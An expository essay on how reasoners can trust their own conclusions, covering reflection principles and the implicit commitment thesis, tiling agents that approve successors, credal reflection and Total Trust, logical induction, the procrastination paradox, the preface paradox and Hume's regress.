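Feferman wrote that adding a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the axioms one already has. The philosopher Walter Dean examined this idea in 2015 as the *implicit commitment thesis*, which says that anyone who accepts a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the theory can express but not prove. The usual example is the statement that the theory is sound.

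Dean objected that a person's reasons for accepting a theory may not extend beyond it. He called a theory *epistemically stable* if someone could have a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige them to accept anything it cannot prove. One of his examples is William Tait's argument that a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic captures exactly the reasoning open to a finitist, someone who does without any completed infinity. Adding uniform reflection to this theory gives all the induction axioms of PA, which is more than the finitist's reasons support. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view, as Dopico (2024) explains it, that PA contains exactly the truths we can grasp from our understanding of the natural numbers alone. Someone who accepts PA for this reason is not obviously obliged to accept a reflection principle that PA cannot prove.

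Two logicians, Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, replied by deriving the commitment from two principles that look much weaker:

- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure turns every proof in theory T′ into a proof in T, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then anyone who accepts T has all the commitments of someone who accepts T′.
- **Axiomatic reflection.** If the same weak theory proves that φ(n) is an *axiom* of T for every n, then anyone who accepts T has a commitment to "for every n, φ(n)".

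For any numbers p and n, T proves the sentence "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)". If p does code such a proof, then T proves φ(n), and the conditional follows. If it does not, T proves that it does not by a direct check of p, and the conditional follows trivially.

Let T′ be a theory whose axioms are all these sentences plus some basic arithmetic. T can prove all of the sentences by a routine method, so by invariance anyone who accepts T also has the commitments of T′. Since the sentences are plainly axioms of T′, axiomatic reflection then gives the general statement that for every p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n). This is uniform reflection for φ. Neither principle is enough alone, since for PA each is compatible with a person having no commitments beyond what PA proves.

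Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable. Whoever accepts PA on Isaacson's grounds must have a general notion of what counts as an axiom of PA, and they think this is enough for the derivation. They also argue that the two principles preserve justification, so anyone justified in believing PA is also justified in believing that it is sound. They allow that Dean could reply that Tait's finitist, who cannot describe primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole, might simply work in it without believing anything about the whole theory. But then Dean would have to explain how people can hold a view about the foundations of mathematics without access to the axioms that express it.

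A defender of Dean could resist the derivation by rejecting axiomatic reflection. The axioms of T′ were acceptable only because T proves each one separately, and making them axioms gives no new reason to accept them all together. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* instead uses the notion of mathematical certainty to argue for a reformulated thesis. Even if the thesis is right, it concerns an idealised believer who has a particular theory in view, and many mathematicians could not write out the axioms of PA.

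If commitments arise in this way, a person should also have the commitments of the enlarged theory, and so on up the sequence. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, prove that repeating the process with their two principles yields every stage of uniform reflection below ω², and they conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω.

### Accepting each statement but not all of them

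Georg Kreisel proposed a way to stop people from hiding answers in notations. A reasoner may move to the theory at a given stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the notation for it describes an ordinal. Kreisel had in mind predicativists, who accept the natural numbers but hold that sets must be built up from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated that such a reasoner can reach every ordinal below the ordinal Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself.

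Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) raises a puzzle about this limit and any other like it. Suppose we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set S. Then the person should be able to see this too, and could go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent. So S cannot contain everything the person would accept.

A predicativist approaches Γ₀ through a sequence of ordinals γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, using essentially the same argument to get from each to the next. Since a predicativist is supposed to understand induction, it is hard to see why they could not conclude that they can reach all of these ordinals, and so reach Γ₀.

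Weaver considers several possible explanations. The person might be unable to recognise S as a legitimate set, as a finitist would be if S were infinite. Their language might be unable to express that S is consistent. They might see that each statement in S has a proof they would accept, yet still be unable to accept all the statements, although Weaver finds it hard to imagine beliefs that would cause this. Or some special limitation might prevent them from grasping all of S at once. Defenders of Γ₀ usually choose this last explanation.

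On the view Kreisel defended, a predicativist follows a rule: after proving that a notation describes an ordinal, she may use the theorems of its theory. She does not accept the general statement that whenever a notation describes an ordinal, the theorems of its theory are true. Kreisel's reason was that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each use of the rule involves the concept just as much. By Kreisel's reasoning, someone could infer q from p and "if p then q" in every particular case but would have to reject the general principle.

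This is compatible with Weaver's later defence of a rule that infers φ from □φ without the corresponding axiom. The axiom that Weaver rejects there implies that proofs using the axiom itself are sound. By contrast, the general statement about ordinals covers only theories that do not contain it, so a predicativist who accepts it moves to a stronger theory without claiming that theory is sound.

The puzzle is a strong objection to anyone who offers a person a complete and intelligible list of what that person can accept. But the person still has no way to endorse everything they will ever accept, so they never reach asserted self-trust, however far they extend their trust.

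### Why successors run out of ordinals

A mathematician who adds reflection principles moves up the ordinals to stronger theories. At T+5 they can say that everything they proved at T+4 was true, and they can then go on to T+6. An agent that builds successors moves down, because it can approve only successors whose theory is weaker than its own.

Each successor has a smaller ordinal than its parent, so the line of agents must end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. The same fact makes every Goodstein sequence reach 0. Starting at a higher ordinal doesn't prevent the line from ending. An agent at T+ω can give its successor T+n for any finite n, but after that the line can have at most n more members. An agent at T+ω² has more choices to make on the way down, but its line also ends.

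The descendants can also prove less mathematics. An agent that starts with PA+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which uses PA, cannot. The first agent cannot solve this problem by building a successor that will add reflection principles for itself later, because to approve that successor, it would have to prove now that the theories the successor will adopt are sound.

### Two ways to avoid the descent

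Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions in which the sequence of successors never ends. These constructions show, without using humans as evidence, that consistent proof-based agents can approve successors as strong as themselves.

The first is an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which has the soundness schema for the *next*. The parent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and the sequence never runs out. In its simplest form, this construction is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that adding one to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ has the soundness schema for T₁, it can then prove its own soundness schema, which by Löb's theorem no consistent theory can do.

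To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attach a condition to each schema. T₅, for example, has the axioms "if the number 5 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever T₆ proves is true". Assuming that ZFC is consistent, even PA can prove of any particular number that it codes no such proof, so each theory can use the schema for the next one. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for *every* number, since that would prove ZFC consistent. T₀ therefore cannot show that renumbering a proof always works, and it remains consistent.

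The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement. It can still derive a contradiction from the assumption that the condition always holds, so it proves that the condition fails for some number, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose an agent that reasons in T₀ decides to press a button as soon as a computer search finds a contradiction in ZFC. The agent would wait forever, even though it could prove that the button will get pressed.

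The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses one theory for every agent and avoids this false belief. It adds a symbol κ for a natural number that the axioms do not specify. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ replaced by κ−1. So if the successor proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the plan is safe for κ−1 steps. Adding the step in which the parent builds the successor gives the κ steps that the parent had to prove safe. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. The successor can approve a successor of its own in the same way.

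If the original theory is true of the natural numbers, the extended theory is true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 7, the new axioms are true when κ is 8, and the same reasoning applies at every other step. The designers can therefore take κ to be as large as they like and conclude that the line of agents is safe for that many steps.

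The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. None of them can prove that κ is greater than 0, and if it is 0, their guarantee covers nothing. They have to pursue a goal that extends κ steps ahead without knowing anything about κ, and it is unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory. A mathematician planning a year's work also relies on conclusions they have not yet reached, but does not think about any such number.

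## Trusting one's future opinions by degrees

Few mathematicians expect every conclusion they reach over the next year to be true. A mathematician might expect nineteen of the twenty lemmas she will feel sure of by the end of the year to be correct. Since the 1980s, philosophers have studied this kind of trust as a relation between a person's present and future credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

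### Van Fraassen's principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people treat their future selves as experts. Write Cr₀ for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for their credences at some later time. His principle, *credal reflection*, is that for every claim A and every number r:

> Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

The bar means "given that". So on the supposition that you will be 90 per cent confident of A next week, you should be 90 per cent confident of it now. (The reflection principles that logicians add to theories are about proofs and have no connection with van Fraassen's beyond the name.)

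Suppose a mathematician is about to spend a week checking a lemma. There is a 60 per cent chance that the check will go well and leave them 95 per cent confident, and a 40 per cent chance that they will find something worrying and end up at 30 per cent. By credal reflection, their credence in the lemma today is 0.95 given the first outcome and 0.3 given the second. Their overall credence today must therefore be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. The general rule follows in two steps:

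1. Cr₀(A) is the sum, over all values of r, of Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r). This is a law of probability.
2. By credal reflection, the first factor is r. So Cr₀(A) is the sum of r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r), which is the expected value of Cr₁(A).

Today's credence therefore equals the expected future credence. The mathematician may be sure that their credence will change, but they cannot expect it to rise on average, because if they did, they should already have raised it.

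This principle is much weaker than asserted self-trust for most values of r, since a person who expects to be 95 per cent confident of many lemmas expects some of them to be false. At r = 1 the two are close, because the principle requires me to be certain of A now, given that I will be certain of A later.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates the principle will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose the mathematician thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that next week they will be exactly 90 per cent confident of the lemma, but on that supposition they are only 70 per cent confident of it now. A bookmaker proposes three deals:

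1. Today, the mathematician sells the bookmaker a ticket for $70, which pays $100 if the lemma is true. If the mathematician's credence next week is not 90 per cent, they cancel the sale.
2. Today, they also bet $10 at even odds. The mathematician wins if next week's credence is 90 per cent and loses otherwise.
3. Next week, if the credence is 90 per cent, the mathematician buys the ticket back for $90.

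Each deal looks fair to the mathematician when the bookmaker proposes it. If the credence reaches 90 per cent, they lose $20 on the ticket and win $10 on the side bet. If it doesn't, they lose the side bet. Either way they are $10 poorer, whether or not the lemma is true.

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Dutch book arguments are especially controversial when the bets are spread over time, partly because they seem to prove too much, such as credal reflection. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general principle without relying on such arguments.

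### Drugs, forgetting and self-doubt

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the best-known counterexamples to credal reflection. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you will take it, credal reflection requires you to be 99 per cent confident now that you can fly. William Talbott's example (1991) involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that one day you will forget tonight's meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your credence that you had it tonight will then be 10 per cent, but it would be absurd to adopt that credence while you are eating it.

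Talbott's example is more relevant to mathematicians. The later self reasons correctly but has less evidence. Someone who checked a long proof this morning may know that in ten years they will remember only that it seemed fine, but that gives them no reason to lower their confidence today.

Briggs restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will *conditionalise* on new evidence and that what they take themselves to have learned will be true. Conditionalising means that after learning E, their credence in A will be what their credence in A given E was before. With a few idealising assumptions, credal reflection then follows from the laws of probability. The drug and the forgotten dinner both violate Briggs's conditions.

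Since hardly anyone can be certain of either thing, Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

> Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which you expect r to be too high, given that you end up at r. In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90 per cent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whether or not he does. If he announces heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly. So your credence in heads now, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, and D is 0.05. In the drug case, D is nearly all of the 0.99, and learning that you will believe you can fly doesn't change your opinion.

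The corrected formula always holds because it only rearranges the laws of probability. For the same reason, it doesn't determine how large D is. A mathematician has to estimate D from other evidence, such as how often their finished proofs have turned out to be wrong or how little they slept.

Being fallible does not by itself make D positive. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a person who sometimes overrates the evidence and sometimes underrates it, and expects the errors to balance. This person is fallible but satisfies credal reflection exactly. Errors are harder to balance near certainty, where there is almost no room to be underconfident. Similarly, Briggs argues that a future credence of 45 per cent in a hard-to-verify hypothesis may well come from reasonable updating, whereas a future credence of 100 per cent is more likely to come from a mistake. Mathematicians are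 often close to certain of what they have proved, so their self-trust most needs correcting in these cases.

Credal reflection gives good advice in one supposed counterexample to it. A scientist at a small-town university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that credal reflection applies here, so the scientist should be less confident today because they expect to have justified doubts later. Someone who believes they have just proved a famous conjecture is in much the same position.

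Briggs also explains why the bookmaker can take money from people who have done nothing irrational. Suppose the mathematician makes the first two deals and their credence does not reach 90 per cent, so the third deal never happens. If it had reached 90 per cent and the lemma had been false, those two deals alone would have earned them $80. The loss is guaranteed only because the third deal depends on the change of mind that the mathematician distrusts. By contrast, a person with incoherent credences accepts bets that would lose however the world had turned out. Briggs calls the mathematician's condition *self-doubt*. It is incoherent to believe both A and its negation, but a person can coherently suspect that they believe both, and may be right.

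### Trusting a source that is unsure of itself

Briggs's restricted principle assumes that people know their own credences exactly. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask how to defer to a *modest* source, one that is not certain that its opinions are the ones that deserve deference. The source can be another person, one's future self or the credences that one's evidence supports.

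Suppose a mathematician is 50 per cent confident that an old proof is correct and plans to reread it next month. The evidence will then support 90 per cent confidence if the proof is correct and 20 per cent if it has a gap. Even after rereading, the mathematician cannot be sure which figure is right, because anyone who knew it was 90 per cent could infer that the proof is correct.

Credal reflection fails here. Given that next month's evidence will support 90 per cent confidence, the mathematician's credence in the proof today should be 100 per cent. But they would do better to follow next month's evidence than today's. If they had to bet at even odds, following next month's evidence would lead them to bet on the proof if it is correct and against it if it isn't.

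Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions: you defer to a source if, for any choice you might face, you would rather let the source's opinions settle it than use your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*. Let X be any quantity, let E(X) be the source's estimate of it, and let E₀ stand for your own estimates. Then for every number t:

> E₀(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

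Given that the source's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. For a claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate of X is the credence in the claim. The principle sets a minimum instead of requiring an exact match, so it allows for a modest source, which may be unsure what its own estimate is. If such a source learned that its estimate was high, that would plausibly only push the estimate higher.

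Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. If you totally trust your future credences, no bookmaker can offer you one choice now and another later that together guarantee a loss, as long as you may decline both and the later options do not depend on what you think by then.

It does not, however, imply that today's credence equals the expected future credence. In the example, the mathematician's credence today is 0.5, but the expected future credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Equality would not be enough for trust either. If the source would give 20 per cent when the proof is correct and 80 per cent when it has a gap, the expected future credence is exactly 0.5, but every bet the source recommends will lose.

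So someone can defer to a future self that doubts its own judgment, and neither self has to believe that all its conclusions are true. But this theory, like Briggs's, uses ordinary probability, which is poorly suited to credences about mathematics.

### Credences about mathematical claims

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a person to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it. So a perfectly rational person would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A mathematician who is 70 per cent confident of a lemma that happens to be provable violates these laws.

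Credences about mathematics can also refer to themselves. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Z equivalent to "the reasoner's credence in Z is below 80 per cent". Z is a version of Gödel's sentence that uses credence instead of provability. Gödel's sentence can be used to show that a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent.

A reasoner that always knows its exact credences cannot have a coherent credence in Z either. If its credence in Z is below 80 per cent, it knows this and is therefore certain that Z is true, so its credence should have been 100 per cent. If its credence is 80 per cent or more, it is certain that Z is false, so its credence should have been 0.

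Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They consider an assignment P of probabilities to all the sentences of a language that can itself talk about P. The assignment obeys the laws of probability, gives 1 to every theorem of some chosen theory, and satisfies the following principle for all fractions a and b:

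> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This allows the reasoner to know its own credences to any degree of precision short of exactness. The interval from a to b is *open*, meaning that it excludes its endpoints, which prevents the contradiction. If P(Z) were below 0.8, P would give probability 1 to "P(Z) is below 0.8", which is Z, so P(Z) would be 1. If P(Z) were above 0.8, P would give probability 1 to the claim that it is above 0.8, so P(Z) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(Z) must be 0.8. The reasoner is then certain that its credence in Z lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but it is not certain whether that credence is below 0.8. It gives that claim, which is Z itself, a probability of 0.8.

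Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists. They match each assignment with the set of assignments that are certain of the right open-interval facts about it, and the theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set. The theorem doesn't show how to find one, and no program could calculate it. P gives 1 to everything the chosen theory proves and 0 to everything it refutes, so a program that calculated P even roughly could sort provable sentences from refutable ones. No program can do this for every sentence once the theory contains basic arithmetic. The result shows that near-perfect knowledge of one's own credences is consistent, but it does not describe a reasoner that anyone could build or be.

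### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable reasoner in the 2017 paper and the longer *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat credences as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and on day n the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at the price Pₙ(φ). A theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of a formal theory. A trader is any reasonably fast program that trades at the reasoner's prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard.

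The definition doesn't include self-trust, or even good reasoning. But if the prices persistently failed to reflect some pattern that a fast program could spot, a trader could profit from it forever, so a logical inductor must eventually learn all such patterns. For example, it learns to be confident of each theorem in an easily generated list long before the theorem prover proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had made without proof. Once enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could trust later ones that he couldn't yet prove.

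A logical inductor's attitude to its own theory resembles many mathematicians' attitude to ZFC. Suppose the theory is consistent. For any number of steps that a program can calculate, the inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will appear within that many steps. But it never becomes certain that the theory is consistent, because its credence in a sentence approaches 1 only if the theory proves the sentence.

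Logical inductors also have a counterpart of van Fraassen's derived rule. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be an easily generated list of sentences, and let f(n) be some day later than n. As n grows, the reasoner's credence in φₙ on day n approaches its expectation, on day n, of the credence it will have on day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this match does not amount to trust. A reasoner could be certain that its future self, like the source whose bets always lose, will reject φ if φ is true and accept it if φ is false. Its current credence and its expected future credence would still match if both were 50 per cent.

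Z rules out a condition one might want for real trust, that today's credence in φ be at least p given that tomorrow's will be above p. If Z is changed to "at ten o'clock tomorrow, the reasoner's credence in Z will be below 80 per cent", then Z is false given that the credence will be above 80 per cent, so today's credence in Z on that supposition should be 0. Van Fraassen's exact version fails for every value of tomorrow's credence, because Z is certainly true given any value below 80 per cent and certainly false given any other. These failures occur without drugs or forgetting, because today's self has information that tomorrow's self cannot use, namely exactly how tomorrow's credence will turn out.

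The self-trust theorem therefore blurs that information. With p and δ held fixed for simplicity, it states:

> Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ]

Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later credence is p or less, rises linearly as the credence goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 beyond that. The sign ≳ means that if the left side is less than the right, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows. So in the long run, the reasoner's credence today in a sentence, given that its later credence will be clearly above p, is at least about p. This is very close to Total Trust for a single claim, although Garrabrant and colleagues reached it from the opposite direction, by weakening "if φ is provable, then φ".

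The theorem holds for Z because a logical inductor's credences in a series of such sentences approach 80 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who can read your credences off a brain scanner. As ten o'clock approaches, any confidence that Z is true undermines itself, and so does any confidence that it is false. Your credence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side of 80 the scanner will show. With p at 0.8, the dimmer switch then stays almost off, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. With p at 0.7, the switch is fully on, and the reasoner's 80 per cent confidence in Z is more than the 70 per cent that the inequality requires. Graded trust therefore avoids the contradiction that asserted trust led to, and leaves the reasoner with a credence of about 80 per cent and slightly unsure of its exact value.

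This trust is also warranted, in a sense. Suppose that, in an easily generated list, every sentence the reasoner considers about 80 per cent likely to be true can eventually be proved or refuted. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent.

So a computable reasoner can have warranted self-trust, and we can show this without pointing to human beings. But the self-trust is graded, and the guarantee is weak in practice. It applies in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and *Logical Induction* says that convergence may take a very long time. At any given time, the reasoner may misjudge how far to trust itself. The theorem also covers infinite sequences of sentences and guarantees nothing about any single lemma. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is far too inefficient for practical use, so a mathematician's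 confidence in this year's work has to come from a faster process.

### Whether the difficulty returns for decisions

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, whereas the parent in the tiling model had to decide whether to build a successor. Trust that is harmless when an agent only forms beliefs can cause harm when the agent acts on it. The procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps leaving a button for its later self to press, also affects the system of Christiano and colleagues. The paradox still arises in a version with a 90 per cent threshold, so trusting by degrees does not prevent it.

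Suppose an agent uses the assignment P and decides every day whether to press the button. It waits if P gives a probability of at least 90 per cent to "I will press the button on some later day", and presses otherwise. P gives probability 1 to this description of the agent.

1. Suppose that, for some day n, P gives less than 90 per cent to a press after day n.
2. A press after day n + 1 is also a press after day n. So P gives less than 90 per cent to a press after day n + 1.
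3. By the open-interval principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement in line 2, and therefore to the agent's pressing the button on day n + 1.
4. But then P gives probability 1 to a press after day n, which contradicts line 1.

So every day P assigns a probability of at least 90 per cent to a later press, and the agent waits for ever. A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the agent waits only when a later press has probability 1, the same argument shows that it is certain every day that it will press the button, but never presses it.

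A deadline does help, at least for a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no program in a series ever halts, the reasoner's credence that the nth one will halt within any calculable time limit approaches 0 as n grows. Suppose an agent with these credences waits only while it is 90 per cent confident that it will press the button before some calculable date, which it may postpone each day. If it never pressed the button, programs searching for the first press would never halt, so by the theorem the agent's confidence would eventually fall below 90 per cent and it would press the button. The agent therefore does act at some point, though perhaps absurdly late. The theorem does not rule out endless waiting by an agent that is content to expect a press some day.

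Demski and colleagues (2025) address decisions more directly: in their paper, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't want to modify that self. They study *updateless* agents, which take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once, and its success depends only on how it behaves, it is easy to show that it gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent has no later decisions left to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required a tiling result to allow for *Vingean* uncertainty, in which the agent cannot predict exactly what its later self will do.

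In the paper's main theorem, the agent decides about each situation separately and knows only that its later self will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility. Roughly, a self-modification that forces some later response is worth as much as an outwardly identical action followed by that response, which is worth no more than the best available combination of an ordinary action and a later response. The agent expects its later choice to be as good as the later response in that best combination, so it does at least as well by not modifying itself.

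Löb's theorem causes no trouble here, but the proof largely assumes the trust it was supposed to explain. Each self-modification may change the response to only one situation and may not force further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that this assumption nearly violates the Vingean requirement.

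*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace this assumption with learning. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice, a self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most the size of that error. For a certain kind of learning agent, the average error shrinks towards zero with experience, although the argument needs further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations affect one another. A small average error offers little reassurance, because a single mistaken rewrite could be permanent. Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

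Demski has since turned to trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project on when one of two logical inductors should trust the other. One inductor represents the scientific and philosophical progress of humans, and the other represents the progress of AI.

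## Rational doubt about one's own reasoning

A person whose trust in their conclusions comes in degrees can rely on each one and still expect some to be false. Authors sometimes admit this in print. In the preface to *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952), the mathematician Raymond Wilder thanked colleagues for their advice and took the blame for the errors readers would find. The 1982 reprint contains three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

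### The paradox of the preface

Wilder presumably believed every statement in the book, since an author who doubted a statement would have changed it. Makinson (1965) built a puzzle on this in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes each claim in a new book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson adds that a philosopher who said "all my present philosophical views are correct" would seem rash, while one who expected some to turn out wrong would just be honest.

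Probabilities show how small doubts add up, though Makinson did not use them. Suppose the book makes 1,000 claims, the author gives each a credence of 0.999, and the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the probability of an error in another. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so the author should think the book probably contains an error. With 5,000 such claims, the probability that the book is free of errors falls below 1 per cent.

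The contradiction depends on closure under conjunction, the principle that someone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q can rationally believe "p and q". The author can apply it 999 times to combine the claims into the belief that the whole book is true, which the preface denies.

Henry Kyburg rejected closure in 1961 because of a similar puzzle about lotteries. If a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will. Kyburg accepted that a rational person's beliefs may be jointly inconsistent, as long as the person never combines them into a single contradictory belief. Many philosophers have since taken the same view of the preface paradox.

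Makinson was less tolerant of inconsistency in 1965, when he tentatively held that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection is not, so the author would have to change some of them to make the set rational. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) describes conjunction as an unreliable rule for uncertain conclusions, but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" one. For example, joining two claims with credences of 0.999 gives a credence of at least 0.998, and each further such claim lowers that minimum by 0.001. A mathematician who combines twenty such lemmas in a proof can still be at least 98 per cent confident of them all, but combining 1,000 might leave no confidence at all.

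Another option is to give up full belief and use only credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this policy to many scientists, and reports that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine wanted to replace talk of knowledge with talk of more or less firm true beliefs. An author who follows this policy has a credence of 0.999 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together, which is consistent. An author could instead reserve full belief for certainties, but would then believe hardly anything in their own book.

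Kyburg's position is harder to hold in mathematics. If all the theorems in a book are true, they are true as a matter of logic, so "at least one of these theorems is false" is a contradiction. A mathematician who believes this about a flawless book therefore has a single contradictory belief, which Kyburg wanted to rule out. Credences handle this case better, but only if credences in provable claims can fall below 1, as a logical inductor's do.

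### Disbelieving a claim and being unable to prove it

The author in the preface case has evidence that some of their conclusions are false, so they do not assert that all of them are true. A formal theory such as PA also does not prove that all its theorems are true, but the reason is not evidence against that claim. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes the statement "if φ is provable, then φ" for any sentence φ that it cannot prove.

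If PA proves each of the 1,000 theorems in a book, it also proves their conjunction. The author, by contrast, doubts that the book's claims are all true, even though the list is finite and written out in full.

Better evidence could remove Wilder's doubt. If a computer verified every proof in the book, Wilder could reasonably withdraw the apology. But no amount of checking would let PA prove its own soundness schema. A mathematician who never made mistakes would have no reason to write such a preface, and Löb's theorem would still apply to their beliefs if those beliefs formed a theory of ordinary strength.

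The preface case is evidence that careful people lack asserted self-trust, although they rely on their conclusions one at a time.

### Hume's regress

A person who admits that their reasoning is fallible might also doubt their estimate of how fallible it is. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that such doubts would eventually destroy all belief. He began with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician who has just found a proof should therefore regard the result as only probable. Their confidence rises each time they reread the proof and when friends approve of it, and is highest when the learned world accepts it.

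The regress then runs as follows:

1. I reach a conclusion and have some confidence in it.
2. I remember that my reasoning sometimes goes wrong, so I lower my confidence.
3. My estimate of how often it goes wrong is also a product of my reasoning, so I lower my confidence again.
4. The same applies to that correction, and so on without end, until no confidence remains.

Contrary to what Hume thought, a finite quantity can survive infinitely many reductions if they shrink quickly enough. For example, if a quantity loses a tenth of its value, then a hundredth of what is left, then a thousandth and so on, about 89 per cent of it survives.

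A new doubt need not lower confidence. Suppose a mathematician estimates that 95 per cent of their proofs are correct, then realises that the true figure might equally well be 92 or 98 per cent. The average is still 95, so their confidence in a new proof should not change.

Even if every doubt lowers confidence, the total effect can be small, because a conclusion can be true even when the reasoning behind it was faulty. Suppose a lemma has a 99 per cent chance of being true if the mathematician checked it properly, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. Suppose also that the check has a 99 per cent chance of being proper if the mathematician's assessment of it was sound, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise, and that the same figures apply at every higher level. With no doubt about the check, confidence in the lemma is 99 per cent. A 1 per cent doubt about the check reduces this to 98.5 per cent,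 because 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.985. The next level of doubt reduces it to about 98.3 per cent. However many levels the mathematician adds, confidence never falls below 98 per cent.

The chance that *every* judgement in the chain is correct approaches zero as the chain gets longer, much as a longer book is less likely to be free of errors. But relying on the lemma doesn't require every judgement to be correct. Peijnenburg and Atkinson also conclude that something reduces to nothing in a repaired version of Hume's argument, though it isn't what many readers have thought Hume had in mind.

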